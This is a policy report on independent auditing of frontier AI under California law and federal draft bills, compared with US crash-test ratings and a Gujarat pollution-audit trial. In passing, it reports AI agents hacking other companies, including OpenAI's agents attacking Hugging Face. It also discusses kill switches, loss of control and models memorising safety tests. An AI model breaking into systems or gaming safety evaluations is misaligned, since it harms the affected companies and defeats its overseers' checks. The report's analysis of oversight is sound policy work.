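| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
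| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, makes the best case for California's approach. Legislators face what the report calls an evidence dilemma. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they lack. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, while public bodies gain powers to check the companies' claims.

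So far there has been more trust than verification. The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

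*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems likely, because officials who see mainly what a company discloses will struggle to notice a skipped test or a misreported result unless a whistleblower or an accident reveals it.

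The summer's incidents support this criticism. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any of them, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, met SB 53's threshold for a report to the government. Much of what the public knows about them came from the companies' voluntary disclosures. Bauer-Kahan has a reason to stress the law's gaps because she is promoting a bill to amend it, but a reporting duty that may not cover an AI system breaking into another company has a serious gap.

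### California's rules for the auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes SB 813 as creating a framework for organisations that assess AI, and AB 1405 as creating a registry for AI auditors. Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs).

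SB 813 changed a great deal in the legislature, as the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. At first, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety. The final law includes neither the commission nor the presumption of reasonable care, and the Senate approved it 37 to 0.

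The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an IVO. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for instance after a misleading report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

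Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, so two IVOs could win approval with methods whose results can't be compared. But the law directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards, where practicable, to promote "consistency, comparability, and reliability". The agency could use this clause to ask every IVO for a few shared tests or a common reporting format. The law would also let it settle for a general statement of good practice.

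SB 813 requires consultation before decisions are made, through working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers understand the models better than most state officials do, and their employers will be held to the standards the engineers help write.

Every year, each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its standards and methods, along with any relevant changes in its governance or funding. It can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The report doesn't have to include the results of any assessment, so legislators might not learn from it how any model performed.

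SB 813 also states that no company has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or sell AI in California. A company might still want an audit in case somebody sues it. The fact that an audit followed one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. This could help a careful developer, but it could also lead a careless one to avoid audits, because a report that identified a dangerous flaw would be damaging evidence if the company had not fixed it.

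### What registration involves

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI developer or user needs in order to comply with state law. An outside check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably count, even if the developer chose to have it done, but a test that measures only what a model can do probably wouldn't.

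The two laws don't fit together perfectly. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but it lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law. The legislature apparently wanted to include organisations that test models but don't want to check paperwork. The agency may need to clarify this in its rules.

To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in up to 500 words, a list of the California laws it audits under, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and give the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditor. Registration doesn't test competence, but customers could compare auditors' stated methods before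 choosing one.

The law is more specific about the audit report, which must contain:

- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results and the documents needed to support them;
- where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency;
- whether the company has followed its own internal safety standards, so far as they are within the scope;
- the limits of the audit, including any important gaps in the auditor's access or evidence; and
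- a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law.

The fifth item would have been useful in several of the evaluations that METR and others carried out by invitation, where readers had to work out for themselves what the evaluator hadn't seen. But the auditor gives the report to the company it audited, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. A company that disliked the findings could choose not to release the report. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years, which would help investigators if something went wrong later.

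Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only where appropriate standards exist. Few exist for tests of frontier models, so this clause will require little at first. It would become stricter without any change in the law if standards bodies wrote more of them.

The rules on independence are fairly strict during an audit but loose afterwards. A registered auditor can't assess its own work or take on a client if another financial or business relationship is likely to impair its judgement. It can't assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the company within the past 12 months, had an important role in the subject of the audit. An individual auditor can't discuss employment with the company during the audit but can the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's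 rules on reports and independence instead.

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and auditing firms can't punish employees for doing so. After giving an auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. If the auditor is an accountant, the state's accountancy board investigates.

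The agency estimated that an earlier version of the law would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The law lets the agency charge registration fees up to the reasonable cost of the scheme. If fees had to raise $5 million and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year. A big accounting firm could afford that, but a research group of 20 people might not register, and California would lose some of the people best able to judge a frontier model. The legislature could avoid this by paying part of the cost from general taxes or by approving lower fees for small organisations.

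### From a faster timetable to compulsory testing

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the state to implement them sooner. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It moves the deadline for the IVO criteria up eight months, to May 1, 2027, and the deadline for the registry up 13 months, to December 1, 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029, because the governor can't amend the statute that sets that date.

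The order also asked the agency whether several stronger measures would work. Under these measures, large developers would have to let IVOs into their laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations. IVOs would verify the frameworks, reports and risk assessments that companies must file, and check repeatedly that each frontier model had a working "kill switch". The legal definition of a critical safety incident would expand to include a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model.

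The agency's recommendations came out on November 18, after it consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI law and regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who once advised the federal government's AI safety institute. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and let it limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

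Common standards would solve much of the problem with compliance audits. In the two-developer example, the state could require extra safeguards for any model that scores 20% or higher on the same set of tasks, with the same number of attempts. Company B would then have to add them too, and a pass would mean the same thing at both companies. The state would have to specify the test as well as the limit, or each company could still choose tasks on which its model scored below 20%.

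The standards would also be difficult to apply to every AI company. Existing state laws on frontier AI place their heaviest duties on a few very large developers. A start-up that builds a tool for dentists can't pay for independent testing at every stage, and checking whether its product could help make a nerve agent would be of little use. The standards would have to vary with the risk, so there would be more of them to write.

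Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). On December 7, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would add mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53. Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release. The state would assign embedded evaluators to large developers to oversee this work.

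That last provision would keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR, and an Illinois developer will retain its own auditor. AB 1 would also require companies to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

AB 1 would also define a large developer by its spending instead of its revenue, covering any company that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. This would include well-funded laboratories that the revenue test could miss because they have no products to sell. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bill would also lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the EU. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss more of them.

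Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1 but expects its authors to fix some technical problems. He reports that several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have praised it, though this doesn't commit their employers. California's justice department is a co-sponsor. But the bill has only just been introduced, and SB 813 shows how much a California bill can change before it passes.

### Two drafts in Washington

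A federal law could replace much of this state regulation. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that Representative Jay Obernolte helped write, would require licensed private auditors to review frontier developers twice a year. It would also override, for three years after it passed, state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. As of December 2026, nobody had formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The next Congress begins on January 3.

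If the draft became law in mid-2027 with this clause intact, it could suspend the Illinois audits before the first one took place and keep them suspended until mid-2030. California's registry might survive, because it regulates auditors and not the development of models. The override wouldn't necessarily reduce scrutiny, since developers would face two federal reviews a year instead of one yearly compliance audit in one state. It would reduce scrutiny if Congress weakened those reviews before passing the override.

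Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* supports the federal draft because it would require IVOs to examine models with their own tools and methods, not just review a company's paperwork. Fathom sponsored SB 813 and has an obvious stake in the spread of IVOs, but the distinction is sound, and it is the main difference between this draft and the Illinois law. However, letting every auditor use its own methods again makes results hard to compare.

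Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Evaluators would not need a licence under it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main alternative in Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

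If evaluators did not need licences, METR and other experienced groups could start at once, whereas a licensing office would first need staff, criteria and time to consider applications. A slow or expensive licensing process could also leave developers legally required to hire an evaluator but with no licensed one available. The drawback of not requiring licences is that a developer could choose a weak evaluator, and the government would have no licence to revoke.

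In 2024, Anthropic argued for prototyping third-party testing so that companies and governments could find out what worked. By 2026, it was nevertheless proposing legal requirements. Fathom reports that Anthropic's policy framework would let the government block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. The leaked draft seems more cautious, since proving an imminent catastrophe in court is much harder than citing an assessor's report.

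OpenAI's policy blueprint also supports independent verification but would give the government only an advisory role. The Great American AI Act falls between the two companies' positions because it would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a deployment. In Fathom's view, this holds developers accountable without giving the government its own veto.

The companies' support is useful evidence that outside testing is practical, because they would pay much of the cost and know what it involves. It is weaker evidence about the right design, because a single federal law would spare them from dealing with several states, and they would rather persuade an adviser or a judge than face an agency that can refuse them.

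### Expertise, fragmentation and whom the audits protect

One of trade groups' two main objections to the state laws is that state agencies lack the expertise to decide who is a competent AI auditor. New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law supports this objection. SB 813's working groups partly address it, but the agency will need its own staff who can recognize self-interested advice from the industry's engineers.

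Their other objection is that different rules in different states fragment the market. Levi and colleagues also describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. For now the laws are quite similar. All three frontier laws follow what Davis Wright Tremaine calls the same "core regulatory template", and Illinois has barred its cities and counties from adding AI rules. SB 813 also tells California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company has already undergone for substantially similar purposes, so a developer might be able to use one audit in both states. The objection will get stronger if AB 1 passes, because a company could then have a state-assigned evaluator in California and an auditor of its own choosing in Illinois.

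The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a poor system could overlook the most consequential ways AI causes harm, or neglect the harms that affect people most. The frontier laws are open to the second criticism because they concentrate on catastrophes. An Illinois auditor could approve a developer whose chatbot gave worse medical advice to women than to men, since that has little to do with the framework. SB 813 is broader and lets an IVO assess the risks of any AI system, but only if somebody asks for it.

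The group was also concerned that assessment might protect companies more than people, and this concern closely fits the first version of SB 813. Under that version, a developer could have bought a certificate and used it to make an injured person's lawsuit harder to win, even if the certifier had tested the wrong thing. Under the final law, a developer can still present its audit in court, and the injured person can ask what the auditor didn't test.

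## American car crash tests: a legal minimum beside independent ratings

The AI laws in Illinois and California are too new to show what a legal duty and outside testing achieve together, but car safety has a much longer record. The United States has had federal safety standards for cars since 1968. The government has also crash-tested and rated new cars since 1978, and an institute funded by insurers has done so since 1995.

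### Three schemes for the same car

The federal standards cover features from windshield wipers to crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and enforces them, but it doesn't approve cars before production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*. Manufacturers certify their own cars.

According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the agency spot-checks cars by buying them from ordinary dealers and sending them to independent laboratories, which follow step-by-step instructions and record the results in a uniform format. If a car appears to fail, the manufacturer can examine it, review the data and question the laboratory's staff. If NHTSA still finds a breach, it can order a recall.

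The written procedures govern only NHTSA's own tests (NHTSA, 2020), so a manufacturer can certify a car in some other way. The manufacturer still has good reason to follow them, because NHTSA may buy the car and test it. A car either meets the standard or doesn't, so certification doesn't help a buyer choose between two legal cars.

NHTSA's star ratings are meant to help with that choice. In the frontal test, a car hits a fixed barrier at 35 mph with a dummy the size of an average man in the driver's seat and one the size of a small woman in the front passenger seat. In one side test, a 3,015-pound moving barrier hits the car at 38.5 mph, and in the other, the car slides into a pole at 20 mph. NHTSA converts the dummies' readings into probabilities of injury, combines them with a rollover score, weighting each part by its share of real-world injuries, and compares the total with the average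 for all cars.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit, runs different crash tests and rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. It buys the cars it crashes, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2017). Some ratings are based instead on a manufacturer's data that IIHS has verified, and others carry over from a model with the same structure.

| | Federal standards | Star ratings | IIHS ratings |
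|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The manufacturer, with spot checks by NHTSA | NHTSA | Mostly IIHS |
| Who pays | The manufacturer, and taxpayers for the checks | Taxpayers | Insurers |
| Result | Pass or fail | One to five stars | Good, acceptable, marginal or poor |
| If the car does badly | Investigation and possible recall | It stays on sale | It stays on sale |

### Why the same crash doesn't always allow a comparison

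Each rating scheme tests every car at the same speed, with the same barrier, dummies and scoring, but NHTSA warns buyers not to compare the frontal rating of a 4,500-pound SUV with that of a 3,000-pound sedan. A crash into a fixed barrier represents a collision with a car of the same weight, but real collisions often involve cars of different weights.

Suppose the two vehicles meet head-on at 35 mph each and lock together. By conservation of momentum, the wreck moves in the SUV's direction at

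(4,500 × 35 − 3,000 × 35) ÷ 7,500 = 7 mph

The SUV's speed changed by 28 mph and the sedan's by 42 mph. In the barrier test, each would have changed by about 35 mph, so the test was milder than this crash for the sedan and harsher for the SUV.

NHTSA allows comparisons of frontal ratings only between vehicles in the same class whose weights differ by no more than 250 pounds. The overall star rating has the same limit because it includes the frontal score. Carrier Management (2026) notes a similar restriction on IIHS's frontal ratings. Buyers can compare side ratings across all classes because every car is tested with the same barrier or pole.

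### The small-overlap test

By 2012, virtually every new car earned a good rating in IIHS's original frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, but people were still dying in those cars. IIHS found that about a quarter of frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured the driver involved only a front corner, as when a car clips a tree. Such a crash often misses the car's main front beams, so the cabin absorbs most of the force.

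IIHS therefore added a harder test, described in its *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). A car travelling at 40 mph hits a rigid barrier with only 25% of its width. The rating combines how far the structure pushes into the cabin, injury readings from a dummy the size of an average man, and engineers' judgement of how well the belts and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. At first, only about 10% of cars got a good rating and 40% got a poor one.

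By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Most often, they strengthened the cabin, for example with a different material or parts a few millimetres thicker. By 2023, virtually every car IIHS tested earned a good rating.

### Cars that were strong on one side

Until 2017, IIHS gave small-overlap ratings only for the driver's side, because every car has a driver but the passenger seat is often empty. In 2016 it ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. One would have earned a good rating for the passenger's side, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

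The 2015 Toyota RAV4 performed worst in the passenger-side test. Its structure intruded 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and the door opened. On the 2014 Nissan Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. Both cars had visibly different structures on the two sides. Two other models looked symmetrical but protected the driver much better than the passenger, probably because the manufacturers had used thicker or stronger material on the driver's side.

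IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to begin with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly, so this wasn't simply cheating. But passengers had less protection than a good rating might have led them to expect.

A second organisation running the small-overlap test on the passenger's side could have prevented this. When IIHS ran its older 40% test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and a Honda CR-V, both did well. It noted that manufacturers sell many models worldwide, and that countries where people drive on the left run the 40% test on the other side. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test, so manufacturers had no similar reason to strengthen both sides for it.

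IIHS began rating passenger-side protection in small overlap crashes in 2017. None of the first midsize cars tested was rated poor or marginal for structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating (Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*). Since 2024, IIHS has combined the driver and passenger sides in one rating.

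### Did the ratings reduce deaths?

IIHS compared its small-overlap ratings with driver deaths in real frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020 (Teoh and Monfort, 2023, *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*). Drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in such a crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal ones, but the 5% reduction was not statistically significant. The estimates are adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight.

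Federal records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the study covered all frontal crashes and probably understates the effect on the crashes the test represents. If a quarter of the deaths occurred in small-overlap crashes, and the redesigns helped only in those, a 12% reduction overall would mean the redesigns prevented almost half of the small-overlap deaths (12 ÷ 25 = 48%).

A larger estimate comes from three IIHS employees, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*. For each test, they estimated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated cars had never risen. Suppose 1,000 people die in one kind of crash in a year, good-rated cars have a 20% lower death rate, and their share has grown from 10% to 80%. The method gives:

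1,000 × 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 167 lives saved

Five crash tests together account for 48,352 lives saved from 1999 to 2024. The driver-side small-overlap test accounts for about 3,600 of them and the passenger-side test for 185.

These totals are much less certain than their precision suggests, because the method credits IIHS with nearly all of the improvement in ratings, although manufacturers were also responding to federal standards and the star ratings. Schumacher and colleagues tried to separate the effects by limiting the analysis to cars with certain safety features, and they argue that the timing of the tests supports their conclusion. But they also report that a 2024 NHTSA study credited no lives to either ratings programme after the first few years of the star ratings, because so many other changes were happening at once.

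For people wearing seat belts, a later study put the benefit of a good driver-side small-overlap rating at 20%, compared with 12% in an earlier study. One possible reason is that the later study counted deaths per registered car, whereas the earlier one counted deaths per crash. If good-rated cars were also better at avoiding crashes, the later method would wrongly attribute some of the lives saved that way to the cars' stronger structure.

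### How ratings and law affect each other

The ratings have often changed faster than the law. IIHS began rating automatic braking systems in 2013. IIHS and NHTSA later announced a voluntary agreement in which manufacturers covering more than 99% of the American market promised to make the technology standard. NHTSA adopted a binding rule only in 2024.

By 2022, NHTSA had finished six of the 22 rules that Congress ordered it to write between 2012 and 2015, all six late, according to *NHTSA facing implementation backlog on mandated safety rules*. But unlike ratings, the law applies to every car, including those whose buyers never look at a rating.

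Even NHTSA's own ratings can be slow to change. The agency planned to add new tests for 2026 models, including one of how badly a car injures pedestrians, but postponed them by a year after a manufacturers' group complained that the agency had not published the pedestrian test procedures (Claims Journal (2025)). Companies can't design for a test or challenge its result if they don't know how the tester will run it.

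### Budgets, staff and why insurers pay

The star ratings cost little for a national programme. In its budget request, NHTSA (2025) lists $7.8 million for them in fiscal year 2024 and $6.5 million in 2025, excluding staff pay, and asks for $5.8 million for 2026. NHTSA chose 37 models for testing in the 2025 model year, so the 2025 budget comes to about $175,000 per model. Together with ratings carried over from unchanged models, those tests covered about 87% of new cars.

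Checking compliance with the standards cost $14.8 million in 2024, but NHTSA asked for $8.5 million for 2026. Its compliance tests had led to recalls of more than 3.5 million vehicles and pieces of equipment since 2022. Its staff is also shrinking, from 782 in 2025 to 590 in 2026, according to NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, though many employees work on other things, such as road-safety grants.

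IIHS received $600 million from insurers between 1999 and 2024, according to IIHS (2026). That is about $23 million a year for all its work, including research on drivers and roads. It also spent $30 million on expanding its test centre, which it completed in 2015. The only figure for the tests themselves dates from 2009, when KPBS's *How Crash Tests Help Bring Traffic Deaths Down* reported that IIHS spent about $1.5 million a year on testing and usually ran two crashes a week. That is around $15,000 per crash, less than the price of many new cars, so the figure probably leaves out much of the expense.

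Insurers have a direct reason to fund IIHS, since safer cars should mean fewer and smaller injury claims. IIHS's *Membership* says members also get data on losses across the industry and software that identifies a car's features from its serial number. An insurer that refused to contribute would still benefit from safer cars, but IIHS has more than 100 members, which write 94% of American private car liability premiums. Each pays in proportion to its premiums.

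Because insurers fund IIHS, it doesn't depend on the companies it rates. But insurers' interests aren't identical to the public's, since insurers gain when claims fall and don't pay for the stronger steel. Schumacher and colleagues calculate that IIHS produced almost $900 of benefit for every dollar insurers gave it, but they leave out what manufacturers spent redesigning their cars.

### What carries over to AI

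Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the US Senate in 2023 that future AI models should have to pass safety tests before release, and compared them to cars and planes. Anthropic now supports binding tests. American cars are a poor precedent for testing before release, because they need no government approval before sale. Planes do need approval, but Boeing certified most of its own 737 MAX, which shows how weak that approval can be.

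The American car system better supports spot checks. A regulator could buy access to a released model as an ordinary customer and repeat the tests the developer reported. The developer would have to disclose its prompts, scaffold, token cap and number of attempts. The regulator would need the power to act on a serious discrepancy. An independent body could also run harder tests on every model and replace them once nearly all models passed, as IIHS does.

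Buying a product to test it works less well for AI than for cars. A car maker can't stop IIHS from buying a car or change it once IIHS owns it, but an AI developer can prohibit benchmarking in its terms of use or change a model on its own servers during a test. Testing a model before release requires the developer's permission or a law that compels access.

Waiting to rate a product until it is on sale is also riskier with AI than with cars. A dangerous car usually hurts people one crash at a time, and a recall can limit the damage, although owners completed only 67% of the repairs in recalls from 2010 to 2014. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers for everyone at once, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon could do irreversible harm before anyone rated it.

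Another objection is that a crash follows well-understood physics, and that an AI model's apparent ability, unlike a car's strength, depends on how hard the tester tries. AISI found this when it raised the token cap in its cyber tests. Fixing the cap would standardise the test, but a criminal could still use more tokens than it allows.

The 2016 results suggest a worse problem for AI. A driver might never hit anything with the untested corner of a RAV4, but someone attacking an AI model can keep trying different approaches until they find one that the developer neglected. Designing a car for a crash test also at least strengthens one side of it, whereas a model that has memorised the answers to a safety test may be no safer at all.

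Car testers can also check their ratings against what happens on the road. NHTSA keeps a record of every fatal crash on American public roads, and IIHS could use it to estimate whether good-rated cars saved lives. Nobody has a comparable record of harm from AI, so it is hard to tell whether models with better safety scores cause less harm. Researchers can't make that comparison for catastrophes that have never happened.

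Finally, car ratings appeal to buyers' concern for their own safety. Pedestrians don't choose the car that hits them, and the government planned its first rating of how well cars protect pedestrians almost 50 years after its first crash ratings for occupants. Many of the worst risks from AI would also fall on people who never chose the model, so public ratings alone would put less pressure on developers to reduce those risks.

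## Pollution audits in Gujarat: a trial of who pays the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The trial changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors at about half of 473 factories. The other factories kept the old system, in which they chose and paid their own auditors. The American car ratings have no comparison group of similar cars whose makers chose and paid the testers, so they can't show how much it matters that insurers, and not manufacturers, fund IIHS.

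### A legal duty and a cheap report

In 1995 farmers took the state to court for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste and sewage into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the auditing experiment. In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to have an outside audit every year. Auditors visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons and measured its air and water pollution. They reported the results in a standard format to the factory and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

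The court had tried to guard against conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed specific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for filing false reports. It could also close a factory that filed no report, or cut off its water and electricity.

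But each factory still chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000 at the board's sampling rates. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The board didn't trust the reports and barely reviewed them. About 30% of the factories in the study filed no audit in a given year, usually claiming that the rule didn't cover them, as many New York employers did with the hiring law.

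### Four changes at once

The trial covered small and medium-sized factories, most of them in textiles, around Gujarat's two largest cities. In 2009 the researchers randomly chose 233 factories for the new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. **Payment.** A central fund, raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
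3. **Repeat measurements.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges were not allowed to audit this class of factory, so they weren't competing with the auditors for work.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per factory, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

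One mismatched reading doesn't prove that an auditor lied, because a factory's emissions vary from day to day. The researchers therefore scored auditors on their average error across many readings. For each pollutant, they subtracted the second team's reading from the auditor's and divided the result by the pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings varied. If an auditor reported 100 units, the second team found 160 and the standard deviation was 120, the score would be −0.5. Honest errors should mostly cancel out over many readings, but habitual underreporting would make the average negative.

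Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 factories in both groups.

### What the auditors reported

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the second team | 56% | 62% |
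| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The new rules cut that by about 80%.

The readings for airborne dust suggest how auditors produced the false figures. Under the old rules, they reported that 93% of factories met the limit, but the second team found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the second team found only 19% in that range. A made-up figure there satisfies the law without looking suspiciously clean. The new rules reduced this practice but didn't end it. Auditors still reported 39% of factories in that range, while the second team found only 14%.

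Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when working under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come just from more honest firms joining the new scheme. A stricter comparison, which also subtracted the second team's readings, gave a result in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

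### Less pollution from the worst factories

Pollution at factories under the new rules fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to other factories in the trial. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

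The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant either. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. Closure warnings and orders to disconnect the electricity made up less than 10% of the board's responses when its inspectors found pollution slightly over a limit, but over 70% when they found more than ten times the limit.

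A few extremely high readings at factories under the old rules account for part of the estimated effect. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think these readings were genuine, because other samples from the same factories were also far above average. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive".

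### Which change made the difference?

The trial can't show which parts of the reform mattered, because every factory under the new rules got the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. The researchers argue that each part depended on the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, a fixed fee wouldn't stop them from looking for a lenient one. Without repeat measurements, an auditor assigned at random could take a bribe, or keep the fee and measure nothing. And if the fee were too low, even an honest auditor couldn't afford to do the work.

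There is weaker evidence about two of the parts. When accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while those reported under the old rules did not. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at factories under the old rules, apparently because they realised that someone might check them there too.

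Accuracy pay probably wasn't enough by itself to make auditors report honestly. An auditor that fell from the top half to the bottom quarter lost 17,500 rupees per factory, while Duflo and colleagues estimate that travel, sampling and laboratory work cost auditors about 26,000 rupees per factory. An auditor that cared only about that year's profit could therefore still have made more money by inventing the readings. The risk of losing its certification, or its place in the better-paid scheme, may have provided the extra incentive to report honestly.

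### What Gujarat kept, and who copied it

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements in 2012, but the High Court didn't approve them until 2015. Software now picks the auditors, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can decide who audits a particular factory. Factories pay a fixed fee. The board was still assigning auditors at random for the 2020–21 audit year, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

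The repeat measurements had not started by 2019. 3ie reports that officials were examining the audit reports instead of sending a second team to the factories. It suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, could explain this. J-PAL describes the 2015 change as an expansion of the reforms it had tested, but without repeat measurements the scheme lacks a central part of those reforms. Neither organisation reports any later measurement of the auditors' accuracy.

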